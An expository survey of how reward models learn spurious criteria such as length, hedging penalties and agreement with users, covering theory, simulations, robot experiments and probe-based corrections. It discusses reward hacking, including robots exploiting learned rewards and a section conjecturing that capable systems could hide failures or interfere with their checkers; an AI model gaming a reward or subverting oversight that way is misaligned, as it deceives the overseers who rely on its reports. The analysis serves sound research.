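According to the main theorem of Moya and colleagues, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero whenever $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{cs}$ is nonzero. They explain in a footnote that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so averages picked at random would produce one with probability zero. The last row of the table is such an exception, because its mean bias and leakage cancel exactly. This cancellation always occurs when the labels depend only on the core feature.

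To see why, suppose that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula with true weights $\theta^\dagger = (\theta_c^\dagger, 0)$. If two answers differ by the vector $\Delta\phi$, then their average chosen-minus-rejected difference over many raters is $(2\sigma(\beta\,\theta^\dagger \cdot \Delta\phi) - 1)\,\Delta\phi$. For small margins this is about $\frac{\beta}{2}(\theta^\dagger \cdot \Delta\phi)\,\Delta\phi$. Averaging over all pairs gives

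$$\mu \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\Sigma\,\theta^\dagger$$

In the linear approximation, training ends at $\frac{2}{\beta}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, and substituting this $\mu$ gives $\theta^\dagger$, whose spurious part is zero. The result also holds without the approximation. At $\theta^\dagger$ the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so the gradient is zero. The loss has only one minimum as long as $\Sigma$ is positive definite, meaning that no combination of features stays constant across all pairs.

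Moya and colleagues' theorem gives spurious features nonzero weight because it treats $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as free quantities, which allows labels that no Bradley–Terry model of the core features could generate. Their assumption that people's preferences would stay the same if only the spurious features changed does not produce any reliance on those features. They mention that the theory does not need Bradley–Terry labels, but they don't mention that Bradley–Terry labels that depend only on core features are always exceptions to the theorem.

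In the example with noisy evidence, the evaluator can come to rely on length even though raters ignore it. Raters respond to utility $u$, but the evaluator sees only $c$, and between two answers with the same $c$, the longer one is more likely to win. If the evaluator could see $u$, length would not help it predict the winner. Rater bias gives length weight more directly, because the labels themselves depend on length. The pairs of Yamamoto and Kawahara also violate the assumption that labels depend only on utility, because the gold answer wins even when the other answer is just as accurate.

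Labels that ignore the feature can still leave some weight on it if training stops early. In the linear approximation, let the core and spurious features have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let the labels depend on the core feature alone. After $t$ gradient steps of size $\eta$, the spurious weight is

$$\theta_s(t) = \frac{\theta_c^\dagger}{2}\left(e^{-k(1-\rho)t} - e^{-k(1+\rho)t}\right), \qquad k = \frac{\eta\beta^2}{4}$$

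The weight on the spurious feature starts at zero, rises and then decays. With $\rho = 0.75$, it peaks at 31% of the true core weight. The model quickly learns that the core and spurious features together predict the choice, but it learns much more slowly which of them is responsible, because few pairs have the two features favoring different options.

Limiting the size of the weights has a similar effect, and further training doesn't remove it. If training penalises the sum of the squared weights, two moderate weights on correlated features incur a smaller penalty than one large weight. With a correlation of 0.75 and a penalty as strong as the curvature of the loss, the core feature keeps 42% of its true weight, and the spurious feature receives a weight equal to 22% of the core feature's true weight.

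### Learned reliance in experiments

Moya and colleagues test their formula on simulated pairs with five core and five spurious features, using 10,000 pairs, 15,000 training steps and 30 runs for each way of producing the data. In one version, they draw the feature differences directly from a normal distribution with a nonzero mean, and the spurious weights grow to the predicted size. This confirms the algebra, but this version has no rater, so it doesn't show whether real preferences produce such a mean. In another version, the simulated rater uses the spurious features when choosing, so a model that learns them is fitting the labels correctly.

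The most informative version has a rater who uses only the core features, so the correct spurious weight is zero. The learned weights overshoot and then drift downward, but they are still larger than the formulas predict when training stops. Moya and colleagues attribute this to margins that have grown too large for the linear approximation. Slow convergence could also explain much of the excess. With their step size and $\beta$, and assuming a correlation of 0.75, the two-feature formula above predicts that the spurious weight peaks at about 4,150 steps and is still 15% of the true core weight after 15,000. These runs therefore don't show that the spurious weight would persist with longer training.

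A further simulation varies the number of pairs from 200 to 50,000, and its labels also depend only on the core features. At test time, the spurious features switch sign. With more data, accuracy on the original distribution rises a little, while accuracy after the switch levels off just below chance. The fit includes a weak penalty and keeps the norm of the weights at or below 1, and that bound could cause some of the reliance on spurious features. But the bound alone is unlikely to push accuracy below chance. With two features of equal variance and a correlation of 0.75, it can raise the spurious weight to at most three quarters of the core weight, which would keep accuracy after the switch above chance. Either the spurious features varied more than the core ones, or they carried information about the labels that the core features did not.

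The source of the reliance is easier to identify in a separate experiment with a small neural network. Each item has a hidden quality score that determines the labels, and a fixed random network scrambles the core and spurious features, so the model has to disentangle them. Models trained on ordinary pairs were right about 70 percentage points more often when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they conflicted with it. Their accuracy was about 25% when the correlation was reversed, and it stayed low as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

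In the published settings, the ten core features have a noise scale of 1, while one shortcut feature has a coefficient of 6 on quality and a noise scale of only 0.15. If these scales are standard deviations, the shortcut measures quality with about 40 times less noise than a single core feature, and over 12 times less than the average of all ten. An evaluator that predicts well has to rely on such a shortcut. This is the length example with a far more precise $s$, so it is unsurprising that extra pairs did not help.

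Moya and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on 5,000 invented comparisons between hotels. The preferred hotel was the one with the higher utility, computed from price, distance, star rating and amenities that suited the traveller. The descriptions also gave details that were not used to compute utility, such as the street number, the building's age, the year of renovation and the size of the lobby. In training, better hotels had better values for these details, with a correlation strength of 0.99. Each test condition used 2,000 pairs.

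| Relation between the irrelevant details and utility | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.25% |
| No relation | 74.00% |
| Reversed | 64.20% |

The drop of 28 points under reversal shows that the model relied substantially on the irrelevant details. It still did better than chance, so it had also learned a good deal about what matters. The text stated the core attributes exactly, so noise in the descriptions can't explain the result. However, the model had to combine several attributes according to the traveller's needs, whereas a single irrelevant detail, such as the renovation year, was almost enough to predict the answer. The model trained for one pass over the data, about 625 updates, so it is unclear how much of the reliance would have faded with longer training. The paper concludes that more data alone would not remove the reliance in language models, but it reports tests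 of sample size only for the linear models and the small network.

### Reward functions that fit the same comparisons

Some comparisons cannot show which feature matters, however long training lasts. Moya and colleagues simulate such a case in reward learning. The true weights on three core features are −1, 0.1 and 0.05, and the spurious feature has a weight of 0. In the only pairs where the spurious feature differs, the second core feature differs by the same amount. The choices therefore determine the sum of the two weights, 0.1, but not how to divide it. Gradient descent from zero always changes both weights equally, so it ends with 0.05 on each. A response with only the spurious feature then scores as high as one with only the third core feature. More pairs would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not change the even split. The main theorem doesn't apply here because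 $\Sigma$ is not positive definite, and the spurious weight persists because the data lack comparisons that would separate the two features.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) studies this problem for reward functions in general. A reward function is partially identifiable if several candidates would fit even unlimited data equally well. Skalse and colleagues represent a data source as a function $f$ that maps a reward function $R$ to the data it would produce. If $R^*$ is the true reward function, a learner with unlimited data may end up with any $R'$ for which $f(R') = f(R^*)$.

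Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the developer wants to do with the reward. Let $g(R)$ be the result of using it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*)$$

for every pair of reward functions. For instance, the constant that the Bradley–Terry formula leaves open for each prompt has no effect on which response is best. When care and length always rise together in the training pairs, the division of weight between them is open too, and it does affect the best response once a policy can write long, careless answers.

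Skalse and colleagues work in an idealised setting with finitely many states and actions. In one of their examples, the data are the true reward's complete ranking of all trajectories (sequences of states and actions). If the outcome of every action is certain, a reward function that reproduces this ranking has the same best policy as the true one. If outcomes are partly random, it may not, because the ranking doesn't show whether a 50% chance of a reward of 3 is better than a sure reward of 1. For a language model, such data would have to rank every possible response to a prompt, including long careless ones that nobody has written. Preference data usually cover a few responses per prompt. "Unlimited data" can therefore mean more labels for the same kinds of pairs or comparisons between new kinds of responses, and only the new comparisons reduce the ambiguity about the true reward.

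When two features usually differ together but not always, their weights can be estimated separately, but doing so takes more data. If the correlation between $\Delta c$ and $\Delta s$ is $\rho$, estimating the two weights to a given precision takes about $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many pairs as it would if the features were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, that is about 50 times as many. A spurious weight that persists across a tenfold increase in data may therefore be due to slow learning rather than a permanent failure.

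### What more comparisons can fix

Moya and colleagues divide an evaluator's shortfall on a new distribution into an estimation term and a shift term. The estimation term is the part caused by learning from a limited sample. Their bound on it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pairs, apart from a constant that comes from penalising large weights. The shift term is the gap between the best weights for the training distribution and the best weights for the new one, and it does not depend on $n$.

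In the length example, suppose someone estimates the weights from $n$ answers with known utility. The weight on length has a standard error of about $0.31/\sqrt{n}$, so the estimate is 0.111 ± 0.031 with 100 answers and 0.111 ± 0.003 with 10,000. More answers therefore make it more certain that the evaluator will reward length. The estimated weight on a feature unrelated to utility, such as the number of exclamation marks in this example, converges to zero as $n$ grows.

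The shift term can include more than the harm from spurious weights, because its benchmark can use spurious features too. Suppose that after training, length comes to signal low utility as reliably as it once signalled high utility. The original score then explains 30.9% of the variance, while the best score for the new answers explains 55.6% by rewarding brevity. An evaluator that ignored length would explain 50%, which is still 5.6 points below the benchmark.

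The causes of reliance respond differently to more pairs of the same kind:

| Why the spurious criterion has weight | Effect of more pairs of the same kind | What would remove the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance correlation in a small sample | The weight shrinks towards zero | More pairs |
| Core and spurious features rarely come apart | The weight shrinks, but slowly | Many more pairs, or pairs chosen so that the features conflict |
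| The features never come apart | None | Pairs in which they differ separately |
| Training stopped early | None if the number of steps stays the same | Longer training |
| A fixed penalty or limit on the weights | Little | A weaker penalty |
| Noisy evidence about the core criteria | The weight settles at a nonzero value | More accurate evidence about content |
| Raters respond to the spurious feature | The weight settles at the size of their bias | Labels that correct for the bias |

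In the row on noisy evidence, a larger network may help where more data does not, if it measures the content more accurately. Extra pairs can still help indirectly if they train the network to recognise correct claims, which lowers the noise in $c$. Moya and colleagues' theory leaves this out because it treats the features as fixed, whereas a reward model learns its features along with their weights.

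The size of a weight is also, by itself, a poor measure of how much it affects choices. *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up paper by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), therefore measures reliance by "spurious energy", the average of $(\theta_s \Delta s)^2$ over the training pairs. In the length example, with the weights of the best linear score, length contributes 0.12 to a mean squared score difference of 1.11, or 11%. If all answers in training had been nearly the same length, the energy would be close to zero whatever the weight, but the weight would still raise or lower the score of a policy that later varied the length of its answers.

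## Why predictive accuracy does not make an evaluator faithful

Developers usually measure an evaluator's predictive accuracy by counting how often it gives the chosen response the higher score on labelled pairs held back from training. Faithfulness is a stricter standard because the evaluator must still agree with people's true preferences after someone has edited the responses or optimised them for a high score. Giving weight to length can make an evaluator more accurate but less faithful.

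The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers use the score to choose responses or to train a policy.
2. Choosing and training change how often each criterion occurs, and which criteria occur together.
3. A criterion that does not itself make responses better may stop predicting utility after such a change.
4. The evaluator can therefore fail on exactly the responses for which developers rely on it.

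An evaluator that predicts accurately can still fail, but whether it does depends on how developers use its score and which changes the policy can easily make.

### Finished essays and a writer in training

Suppose a teacher wants to pick the best of 100 finished essays, using the noisy measurements of content and length from the earlier numerical example. If she scores the essays on content alone, the top one has an expected utility 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Adding length to the score raises this to 1.87. Although length is spurious, it is useful evidence here because nobody can pad the essays any more.

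If the students learn how the score works and can revise their essays, an average essay with 17 extra units of padding scores as high as the expected winner, but its utility is still average. A policy in training is in the same position because it writes the responses that the evaluator scores. The responses it produces after optimisation form the policy-induced distribution. Held-out pairs come from an earlier distribution, so high accuracy on them is only indirect evidence of how the evaluator performs on the new one.

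Best-of-N selection is closer to the teacher's situation because it picks from drafts that already exist. Length remains useful there as long as the policy's longer drafts tend to be more careful, as the longer training answers did.

### Causal Goodhart

The argument is a special case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms behind it. In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. Selection still helps on average, but by less than the measure suggests.

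The causal variant of Goodhart's law requires an intervention, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where one can occur. Someone can act on a shared cause, as when a teacher trains general test-taking skills that affect two test scores, which may then correlate less than before. Someone can also act on an intermediate variable between the goal and the measure. Or they can change the measure directly, as when a teacher alters grades, which does not improve learning even if grades tracked it well before.

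*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the causal variant of Goodhart's law to a reward model that has learned to use answer length, so that optimisation yields longer answers that are no better. The paper reserves the adversarial variant for policies that actively manipulate the measure, which its models were too weak to do. Manheim and Garrabrant instead class a case as adversarial when an agent responds to an incentive by changing a cause of the measure that the designer overlooked, and padding seems to fit that description. Under either classification, a policy can pad its answers without any intention to deceive.

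A correlation can also stop holding without any optimisation. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. Every training comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, so a reward model can predict every label from colour alone. When it later compares a large blue box with a small red one, it may wrongly prefer the small one.

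Moya and colleagues give a formula for the resulting loss. If the core features keep the same average differences, moving from training pairs $P$ to new pairs $Q$ changes the average log-probability of the correct choice by about

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\theta_s\big(\mu_s^{Q} - \mu_s^{P}\big)$$

A nonzero $\theta_s$ does no harm to first order when the average spurious difference between the better and the worse response, $\mu_s$, stays the same. But the formula takes the new pairs as given, whereas a policy trained on the score produces the new responses itself. Training rewards the policy for adding the spurious feature to good and bad answers alike, which shrinks $\mu_s$.

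### Gaming and improvement

The effect of rewarding a feature also depends on the easiest way to obtain it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, study people who adapt to a scoring rule, such as job applicants who know that a hiring model counts open-source contributions. A person with features $x$ picks the change $a$ that maximises $f(x+a) - c(a;x)$, the new score minus the cost of changing. The rule $f$ encourages improvement if the true outcome $Y$ rises on average once people have adapted:

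$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{after adapting}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y] > 0$$

An evaluator encourages gaming when it rewards features that predict the outcome but don't cause it. For example, open-source contributions may predict engineering skill because contributing makes people better engineers, or merely because skilled engineers contribute more. Rewarding contributions can improve skill in the first case, but in the second, extra contributions leave skill unchanged. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out that earlier work on strategic classification assumed that the true outcome never changes when people modify their features. Under that assumption, no adaptation can be an improvement.

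Miller and colleagues give an example showing that a rule that uses a non-causal feature does not always encourage gaming. A cause $X$ raises the outcome $Y$, $Y$ raises a symptom $Z$, and the rule scores only $Z$. People can change both $X$ and $Z$, and changing them together may take less effort than changing $Z$ alone. For example, if changing $X$ by $a_X$ and $Z$ by $a_Z$ takes effort $\tfrac{1}{2}(a_X^2 - a_X a_Z + 1.25\,a_Z^2)$, everyone raises $Z$ by 1 and $X$ by 0.5, and the outcome improves by 0.5. By the same reasoning, rewarding length would improve answers if adding useful content were the easiest way to lengthen them.

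Their main theorem concerns a general procedure that takes data and the costs of changing variables, and either returns a rule that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. Anyone with such a procedure could find the direction of every causal link in a set of variables, given only a list of which variables are directly linked. To test the link between length and quality, they would make quality the outcome and make everything except length too costly to change. If the procedure returns a rule, length affects quality. Otherwise, quality affects length. The proof assumes that the variables are bounded and that, wherever a causal link exists, some change to the cause would raise the effect on average.

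Observed data alone generally cannot establish the direction of a causal link, so neither can high accuracy on that data. A developer may still find a good rule by luck, as the counterexample allows, but the theorem rules out a method that reliably finds one without any causal knowledge.

### Accurate rewards and failed robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran an early systematic test with simulated robots. They recorded 324 trajectories from an expert policy mixed with varying amounts of random action, and used a known reward function to decide which trajectory won in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. A small neural network learned a reward from these pairs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and, for comparison, another on the known reward function.

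| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the poor policy trained on it above the policy trained on the true reward, so weak optimisation can't explain the failures. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network gave it a small positive weight, and the policy spun the arm far faster than usual. When Tien and colleagues removed the features that didn't affect the true reward, performance improved drastically.

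The feeding robot failed differently. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the spoon and the mouth instead of a smaller distance, so the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The network had learned a core criterion, position relative to the mouth, in the wrong form, and removing irrelevant features did not help.

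Noisy labels made accuracy even more misleading. Tien and colleagues simulated a rater who chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and mislabelled under 3% of pairs. They measured each learned reward's distance from the true reward, where zero means equivalent. The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels on the training distribution (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that the policies visited (0.164 against 0.130). These gaps are small and come from three runs, but using a larger network similarly moved the learned reward closer to the true one on the training data and further from it on the policy's states.

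More data did not fix the failures in the reaching and scratching tasks, but in the feeding task it raised success from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 60.3% with 52,326. Tien and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call performance very low regardless of data size. They also report an exception with a simulated running robot, whose true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input. There, the reward learned from the largest data set correctly ranked the true-reward policy higher. These experiments used small networks and hand-built features, so the failure rates don't carry over to language models, but they show that a learned reward with test accuracy above 95% can still produce a nearly useless policy.

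### Small average error and large regret

The gap between accuracy and performance does not require a neural network. Regret is the utility lost by following the score instead of the true preferences. Suppose a prompt has finitely many possible responses, and the data contain response $y$ with probability $D(y)$. If the score's average absolute error is

$$\varepsilon = \sum_y D(y)\,|r(y) - U(y)|$$

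then its error on any one response is at most $\varepsilon / D(y)$. A policy that always writes the highest-scoring response therefore has a regret of at most $2\varepsilon / D_{\min}$, where $D_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest response. A sufficiently small average error does guarantee low regret, then, provided that every response has a positive probability in the data.

For language models, low average error on the data is almost no guarantee of low regret, because most possible responses are extremely rare. Suppose ordinary answers have a utility and a score of 5, while one padded answer has a utility of 0 and a score of 10. If the padded answer makes up one in a million responses in the data, it adds only 0.00001 to the average error. Yet a policy that always writes it has a regret of 5, and a held-out test of ordinary size would almost certainly not include it.

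### Apparent success

Moya and colleagues raise the possibility that future systems could generalise in much more harmful ways than today's wordy or flattering models. One criterion that could cause this is apparent success, or how successful an action looks to whoever judges it. During training, the best way to look successful is usually to do the task well and report it honestly, so apparent success is closely correlated with good conduct. A system trained on such data may give weight to both.

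A more capable system may be able to take actions that no training example contained, such as hiding a failure or interfering with the people who check its work. These actions could look very successful while being dishonest or harmful. The correlation between apparent success and good behavior would then break because the system had more actions available, even though its weights and the judges' standards had not changed.

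Milder versions of this failure already exist. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent can learn to run right instead of to collect the coin. Extending this result from games to systems that subvert oversight is conjecture. It assumes that apparent success still outweighs honesty after training, and that nobody has trained the system on comparisons where the two conflict. The hotel experiment, in which the experimenters reversed the correlation themselves, supports neither assumption.

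### The penalty for moving away from the data

Much of the argument does not hold when training includes a KL penalty. The optimal policy then preserves the relative frequencies of responses to the same prompt that have equal scores, so their average utility is the same as under the reference policy. In effect, the policy selects among responses that the reference policy could already write, much as the teacher selects among finished essays.

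If the features are normally distributed, as in the essay example, a policy that has moved 10 units of KL divergence gains 3.33 units of utility when the evaluator uses length and 3.16 when it ignores length, so the spurious criterion makes the trained policy better.

This result depends on how the reference policy writes. If human authors wrote longer answers when they took more care, but the reference policy pads good and bad answers equally, the gain with the length-based score falls to 2.94. Ignoring length is then better. Developers can check this before training by asking experts to rate a sample of the reference policy's responses.

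The effect of optimising against an evaluator also depends on which responses it scores highest. Suppose a padded answer occurs once in a million responses and scores five points above the rest. With a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy writes it about 2% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy writes almost nothing else. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that over-optimising a measure can be either useless for the goal or actively harmful to it, depending on how often the two differ by extreme amounts.

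Tien and colleagues tried a KL penalty on their robots at four strengths, and it did not help. They estimated the divergence with a second network that was fixed during training, and the policy apparently learned to exploit that network too. Language models avoid this problem because developers can compute the reference policy's probability for any response directly. The penalty is therefore a better defence for language models than the robot result suggests, but its protection depends on $\beta$, which developers must choose without knowing what the rare high-scoring responses look like.

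### Features that people want

People may choose long or friendly answers because they like them. If they would still do so after considering what the extra words contribute, the feature is a core criterion and the argument does not apply to it. Miller and colleagues note that the distinction between gaming and improvement often reflects a moral judgement, usually from the standpoint of whoever runs the system. A developer who calls friendliness spurious may therefore be overruling the users.

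Predictive accuracy is not enough even when the feature is one that people want. The feeding robot's reward used a feature that mattered, but the policy optimized it past the point where it helped. A reader who prefers 300 words to 100 may not prefer 3,000 to 300, and pairs of short answers can't show where the preference stops.

### Preferences that the data do not identify

A preference can exist without showing in the training pairs. The patient who asked about ibuprofen has a view about a long, careless answer even if no pair contained one, and a new comparison can reveal it. This answers a more radical objection, that faithfulness to true preferences is meaningless because nobody can recover them from choices, as the results on partial identifiability confirm.

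Researchers can test an evaluator's faithfulness without a complete utility function by making edits that clearly shouldn't change the score, such as repeating the question three times, and checking whether it changes. An evaluator that fails such a test is unfaithful under any plausible account of what the patient wants. Passing is weaker evidence, since the test covers only the edits that someone thought to try.

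The objection is stronger where informed people disagree consistently, as the psychiatrists with conflicting clinical frameworks did. There may then be no single preference for an evaluator to be faithful to. Developers can still specify whose preferences the evaluator should capture and test it against those.

### The cost of ignoring a predictive feature

Removing length from the score discards information, which makes the chosen essay slightly worse in the essay example. This is worthwhile only if the relationship between length and utility weakens enough after optimisation. In the example, utility and length have a covariance of 1 in training. If the variance of length stays the same, the score that uses length explains more of the variance in utility than content evidence alone does, until the covariance falls below about 0.55.

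A developer could include length as a criterion in an evaluator that ranks finished answers but leave it out of one that trains a policy, because training can weaken the link between length and quality. Estimating how much of that link remains requires expert ratings of responses from the trained policy.

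## Finding and suppressing spurious criteria inside a trained reward model

A developer who wants a reward model to ignore length first has to find out whether length affects its scores. Researchers correlate the scores with length, change a response's length and score it again, or look for a representation of length in the model's internal activations. These tests can give conflicting results for the same model.

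### Correlating the score with the feature

The quickest test divides a set of responses by whether they have the feature, say with $W = 1$ for long responses and $W = 0$ for short ones, and compares the average scores:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid W = 1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid W = 0]$$

A large difference shows that length predicts the score on these responses, but not that the model uses length. In the earlier numerical example, with content evidence $c$ and length $s$, utility has a correlation of 0.45 with length, so a perfect evaluator would look biased. A correlation of zero doesn't show that a model ignores length, either. In the same example, the score $c - 0.2s$ is uncorrelated with length, although it falls by one point for every five units of padding.

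Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *RATE* with a classifier that judges whether a film review is positive, so length should have little effect on its scores. They selected reviews so that length and positive sentiment were increasingly correlated. The difference in average scores between long and short reviews changed sharply, although the classifier stayed the same.

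### Editing the feature and scoring again

A more direct test changes the feature in a response and measures the change in score. The average of this change over many responses is the average treatment effect:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(X, Y(1)) - r(X, Y(0))\big]$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of the same response with and without the feature, identical in every other respect.

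Researchers usually make such pairs for features like sentiment or complexity by asking a language model to rewrite the response, but the model often changes more than they asked for. Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the score of one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which looks like a penalty on initial vowels.

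Their remedy is to rewrite twice. The second rewrite restores the initial vowel but not the typos, so comparing the two rewrites isolates the effect of the vowel. In this example, both rewrites scored −5.6. Over the whole data set, the double-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the estimates from a single rewrite and from the simple comparison fell further below zero. The method assumes that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the effects of the other features.

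For several leading reward models, the double rewrite gave a much smaller effect of length than the simple comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may be an artefact of simple comparisons. But their first assumption is doubtful for length, because lengthening an answer tends to add content and shortening it tends to remove content, so these changes don't cancel. Added content would normally raise the score, so the double rewrite probably still overstates the effect of length, and the effect of padding alone may be smaller still.

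Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use narrower edits, such as inserting filler or pruning redundant sentences, to hold content fixed. A classifier then rejects edits that alter the meaning. They flag a pair of responses as length-biased if the preference reverses in more than half of the edited comparisons. The number of reversals also depends on how close the original scores were, because even a tiny effect of length can reverse a near-tie.

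If an edit changes only one feature and the score changes, the score responds to that feature on the responses tested, but the feature isn't necessarily spurious. Reber and colleagues also acknowledge that measuring this effect doesn't show how a policy trained on the score would behave.

### Finding the feature in the activations

A reward model represents each response as a vector $h$ of activations, from which its last layer computes the score. A probe is a direction in the space of these vectors along which responses with a feature differ from those without it. If a classifier can tell long responses from short ones using $h$ alone, the network encodes length, but the score need not depend on it. Suppose the last layer is linear, so that $r = w \cdot h + b$, and let $p$ be a probe scaled to length 1. Deleting the part of $h$ that lies along $p$ changes the score by

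$$-(w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

A probe direction $p$ can separate long responses from short ones even if the reward model's score doesn't depend on it. If $w$ is the weight vector that turns the final activations into a score, moving the activations along $p$ leaves the score unchanged when $w \cdot p = 0$. A probe is therefore evidence that the model uses length only if someone also deletes $p$ from the activations, scores the responses again, and finds that the scores change. Even then, length may not explain the change, because the deletion removes everything that varies along $p$. This includes carefulness if the long responses used to find $p$ were also more careful.

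### Biases in five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, combined editing and probing on five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which applies the same training pipeline to different language models. These three are built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and on Qwen models with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The other two are an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from AllenAI and a 2023 OpenAssistant model built on the DeBERTa network.

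To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues had a language model write three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a verbose version of the correct answer that was almost three times as long. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was concise, no better than chance, and 83.7% of the time when it was verbose. The four newer models had the opposite bias. AllenAI's model, for example, chose the correct answer 81.2% of the time when it was concise but only 56.2% when it was verbose. Fein and colleagues suspect that training data curated against verbosity caused the reversal.

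Correlation would also wrongly suggest that AllenAI's model favors long responses. Its scores have a correlation of 0.37 with length on the benchmark RewardBench2, but they drop when a response is edited to be more verbose. Some of that drop may be a response to the added material, because the editing instruction asked for more explanation and additional context.

Fein and colleagues tested for a bias against expressed uncertainty by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. A reward model should still score a hedged correct answer above a wrong one, and if an answer is wrong, it should prefer the hedged version to the confident one. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On multiple-choice arithmetic, the Skywork Llama model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 0.7% of the time.

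To test for position bias, they listed four options in the prompt and moved the correct one from A to D. The DeBERTa model favored the last option, while the newer models tended to favor the first over the last. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 0.8 to 27.7 points, depending on the model and benchmark.

To test for agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest when the user suggested nothing. If a model cannot answer a question, the user's opinion is reasonable evidence, and deferring to it isn't clearly a fault. The researchers then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. The models agreed with a wrong suggestion on 23.7% to 63.3% of these questions.

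A model can pass the filter without knowing the answer, since guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. Guessing may explain why the DeBERTa model agreed with a correct suggestion on only 60.2% of questions, although it had earlier picked the correct answer on all of them. Much of its 63.3% agreement with wrong suggestions may therefore reflect unstable choices. AllenAI's model gives clearer evidence of a bias towards the user, because it agreed with 99.6% of correct suggestions and 58.3% of wrong ones.

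### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues correct a bias by deleting its probe direction from the activations. For length, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the reward model on verbose and concise correct answers, and record the final-layer activations at the last token of each.
2. Subtract the average activation for the concise answers from the average for the verbose ones, and scale the difference to length 1. The result is the probe $p$.
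3. For each new response, replace the activation $h$ with $h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$. With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the whole component along $p$.
4. Compute the score from $h'$ with the unchanged last layer.

To correct several biases at once, they first make the probes perpendicular to one another, so the procedure never subtracts the same component twice. If the last layer is linear and $\alpha = 1$, the correction is equivalent to replacing $w$ with $w - (w \cdot p)\,p$, so a developer could apply it once and use the model as usual.

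The table gives results before and after the correction. The last column is the average drop in accuracy across four benchmarks when the correct answer is hedged.

| Reward model | Chooses concise correct answer | Chooses verbose correct answer | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
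| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 |

The correction reduced the length gap in every model, though only slightly in the Skywork Llama model, and almost eliminated the loss from hedging. The DeBERTa model's accuracy on verbose answers collapsed because it had depended on the length bias, and removing that bias could not enable the model to recognise correct arithmetic.

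Removing the penalty on hedging also weakened a preference the model should have, since a plain correct answer is more useful than a hedged one. On arithmetic questions that it ranked correctly, the Skywork Llama model always preferred the plain correct answer to its hedged version before the correction, but only 59.9% of the time afterward.

The strength of the correction also matters. In a related test, Fein and colleagues appended a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and measured whether the reward model favored higher confidence on questions it ranked correctly. Full removal raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork Llama model. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the Llama model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

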